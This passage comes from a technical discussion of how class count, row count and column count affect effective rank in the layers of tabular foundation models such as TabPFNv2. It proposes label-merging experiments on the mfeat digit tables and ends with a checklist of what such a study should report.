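Ten digits can be split into five pairs in 945 ways and into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the experimenter should average over many groupings. The experimenter should also vary the number assigned to each label, because Biloš and colleagues found that the models' predictions depend on class order.

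If the class-count explanation is right, effective rank at TabPFNv2's last layer should fall as the labels merge. In the benchmark, average effective rank rises by about two for each extra class. If class count accounts for all of that rise, going from ten labels to two should lower effective rank by about 16. If the rise is instead due to the number of rows, the number of columns or the use of digits, effective rank should stay the same, because merging labels changes none of them.

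Measuring the between-class variance twice, once for the merged groups and once for the original digits, would show how much the model still separates digits within the same group. The next table gives two extreme cases for a layer where all images of the same digit have the same representation.

| Labels supplied | Effective rank if only the groups differ | Effective rank if all ten digits stay equally far apart | Variance between groups in the second case |
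|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 44% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 11% |

A similar experiment on image classifiers suggests that the truth could lie between these extremes. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, 2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels. The last layer showed neural collapse into five clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. The researchers found these smaller clusters without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on them that recovered the ten classes with over 93% accuracy on test images. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data.

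Yang, Steinhardt and Hu saw the effect in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG. It also depended on the classes. When they used CIFAR-100's official groups, which put similar classes together, bicycles and motorcycles became mixed up while buses remained separate. They did not report effective rank, but their results show why merging labels may not remove the corresponding directions.

This also makes the result of the proposed experiment ambiguous if effective rank does not fall. A model may still have to recognise all ten digits to tell {0, 3, 4, 7, 8} from {1, 2, 5, 6, 9}. The rank might therefore not fall because the task still involves ten kinds of input, unlike an ordinary two-class tabular dataset.

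A second useful comparison is between the 400 rows that show only two of the digits and 400 rows spread equally over all ten. If effective rank falls when digits are removed but not when labels are merged, it depends on the variety of the inputs rather than the number of labels.

The experimenter could also split each of the five pairs at random into two labels. The model would then receive ten labels but could tell apart at most five groups. An effective rank close to that for ten real digits would suggest that the number of labels itself matters. In TabICLv2, this is most likely in the early layers of the context rows, which contain a learned vector for each label.

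The six mfeat tables can also be used to test the effect of the number of columns. They describe the same digits but have between 6 and 240 columns, so if the labels are held fixed, any differences in effective rank between the tables must come from the columns. However, the columns differ in kind as well as number. MiceProtein, a table from the same benchmark with eight classes and 77 columns, would be a useful second source.

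Biloš and colleagues ran something close to the two-label condition. To make predictions independent of class order, they replaced each task with C separate tasks of the form "this class or any other", using the same rows and columns. Accuracy did not change, and a ten-class mfeat table took about ten seconds. They also shuffled the labels before running the models on ten datasets, which lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy from 0.874 to 0.497. They did not report effective rank for either experiment, so measuring it would require repeating the runs, which take little compute, and saving the activations.

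### What to report

A study of effective rank and class count should state:

- the formula, since "effective dimension" means the exponential of the entropy in Janik and Witaszczyk and the participation ratio in Yadav;
- whether the activations were centred or standardised;
- what each row of the activation matrix represents, including the token or cell, and whether it comes from a context row or a query row;
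- the number of rows, n, in the matrix itself, not just in the dataset;
- the width of the layer;
- the class count, C, and the size of each class;
- the spread of results over datasets as well as the average, with related datasets identified;
- the results for each class count separately, because two broad groups can hide the influence of a few ten-class tables.
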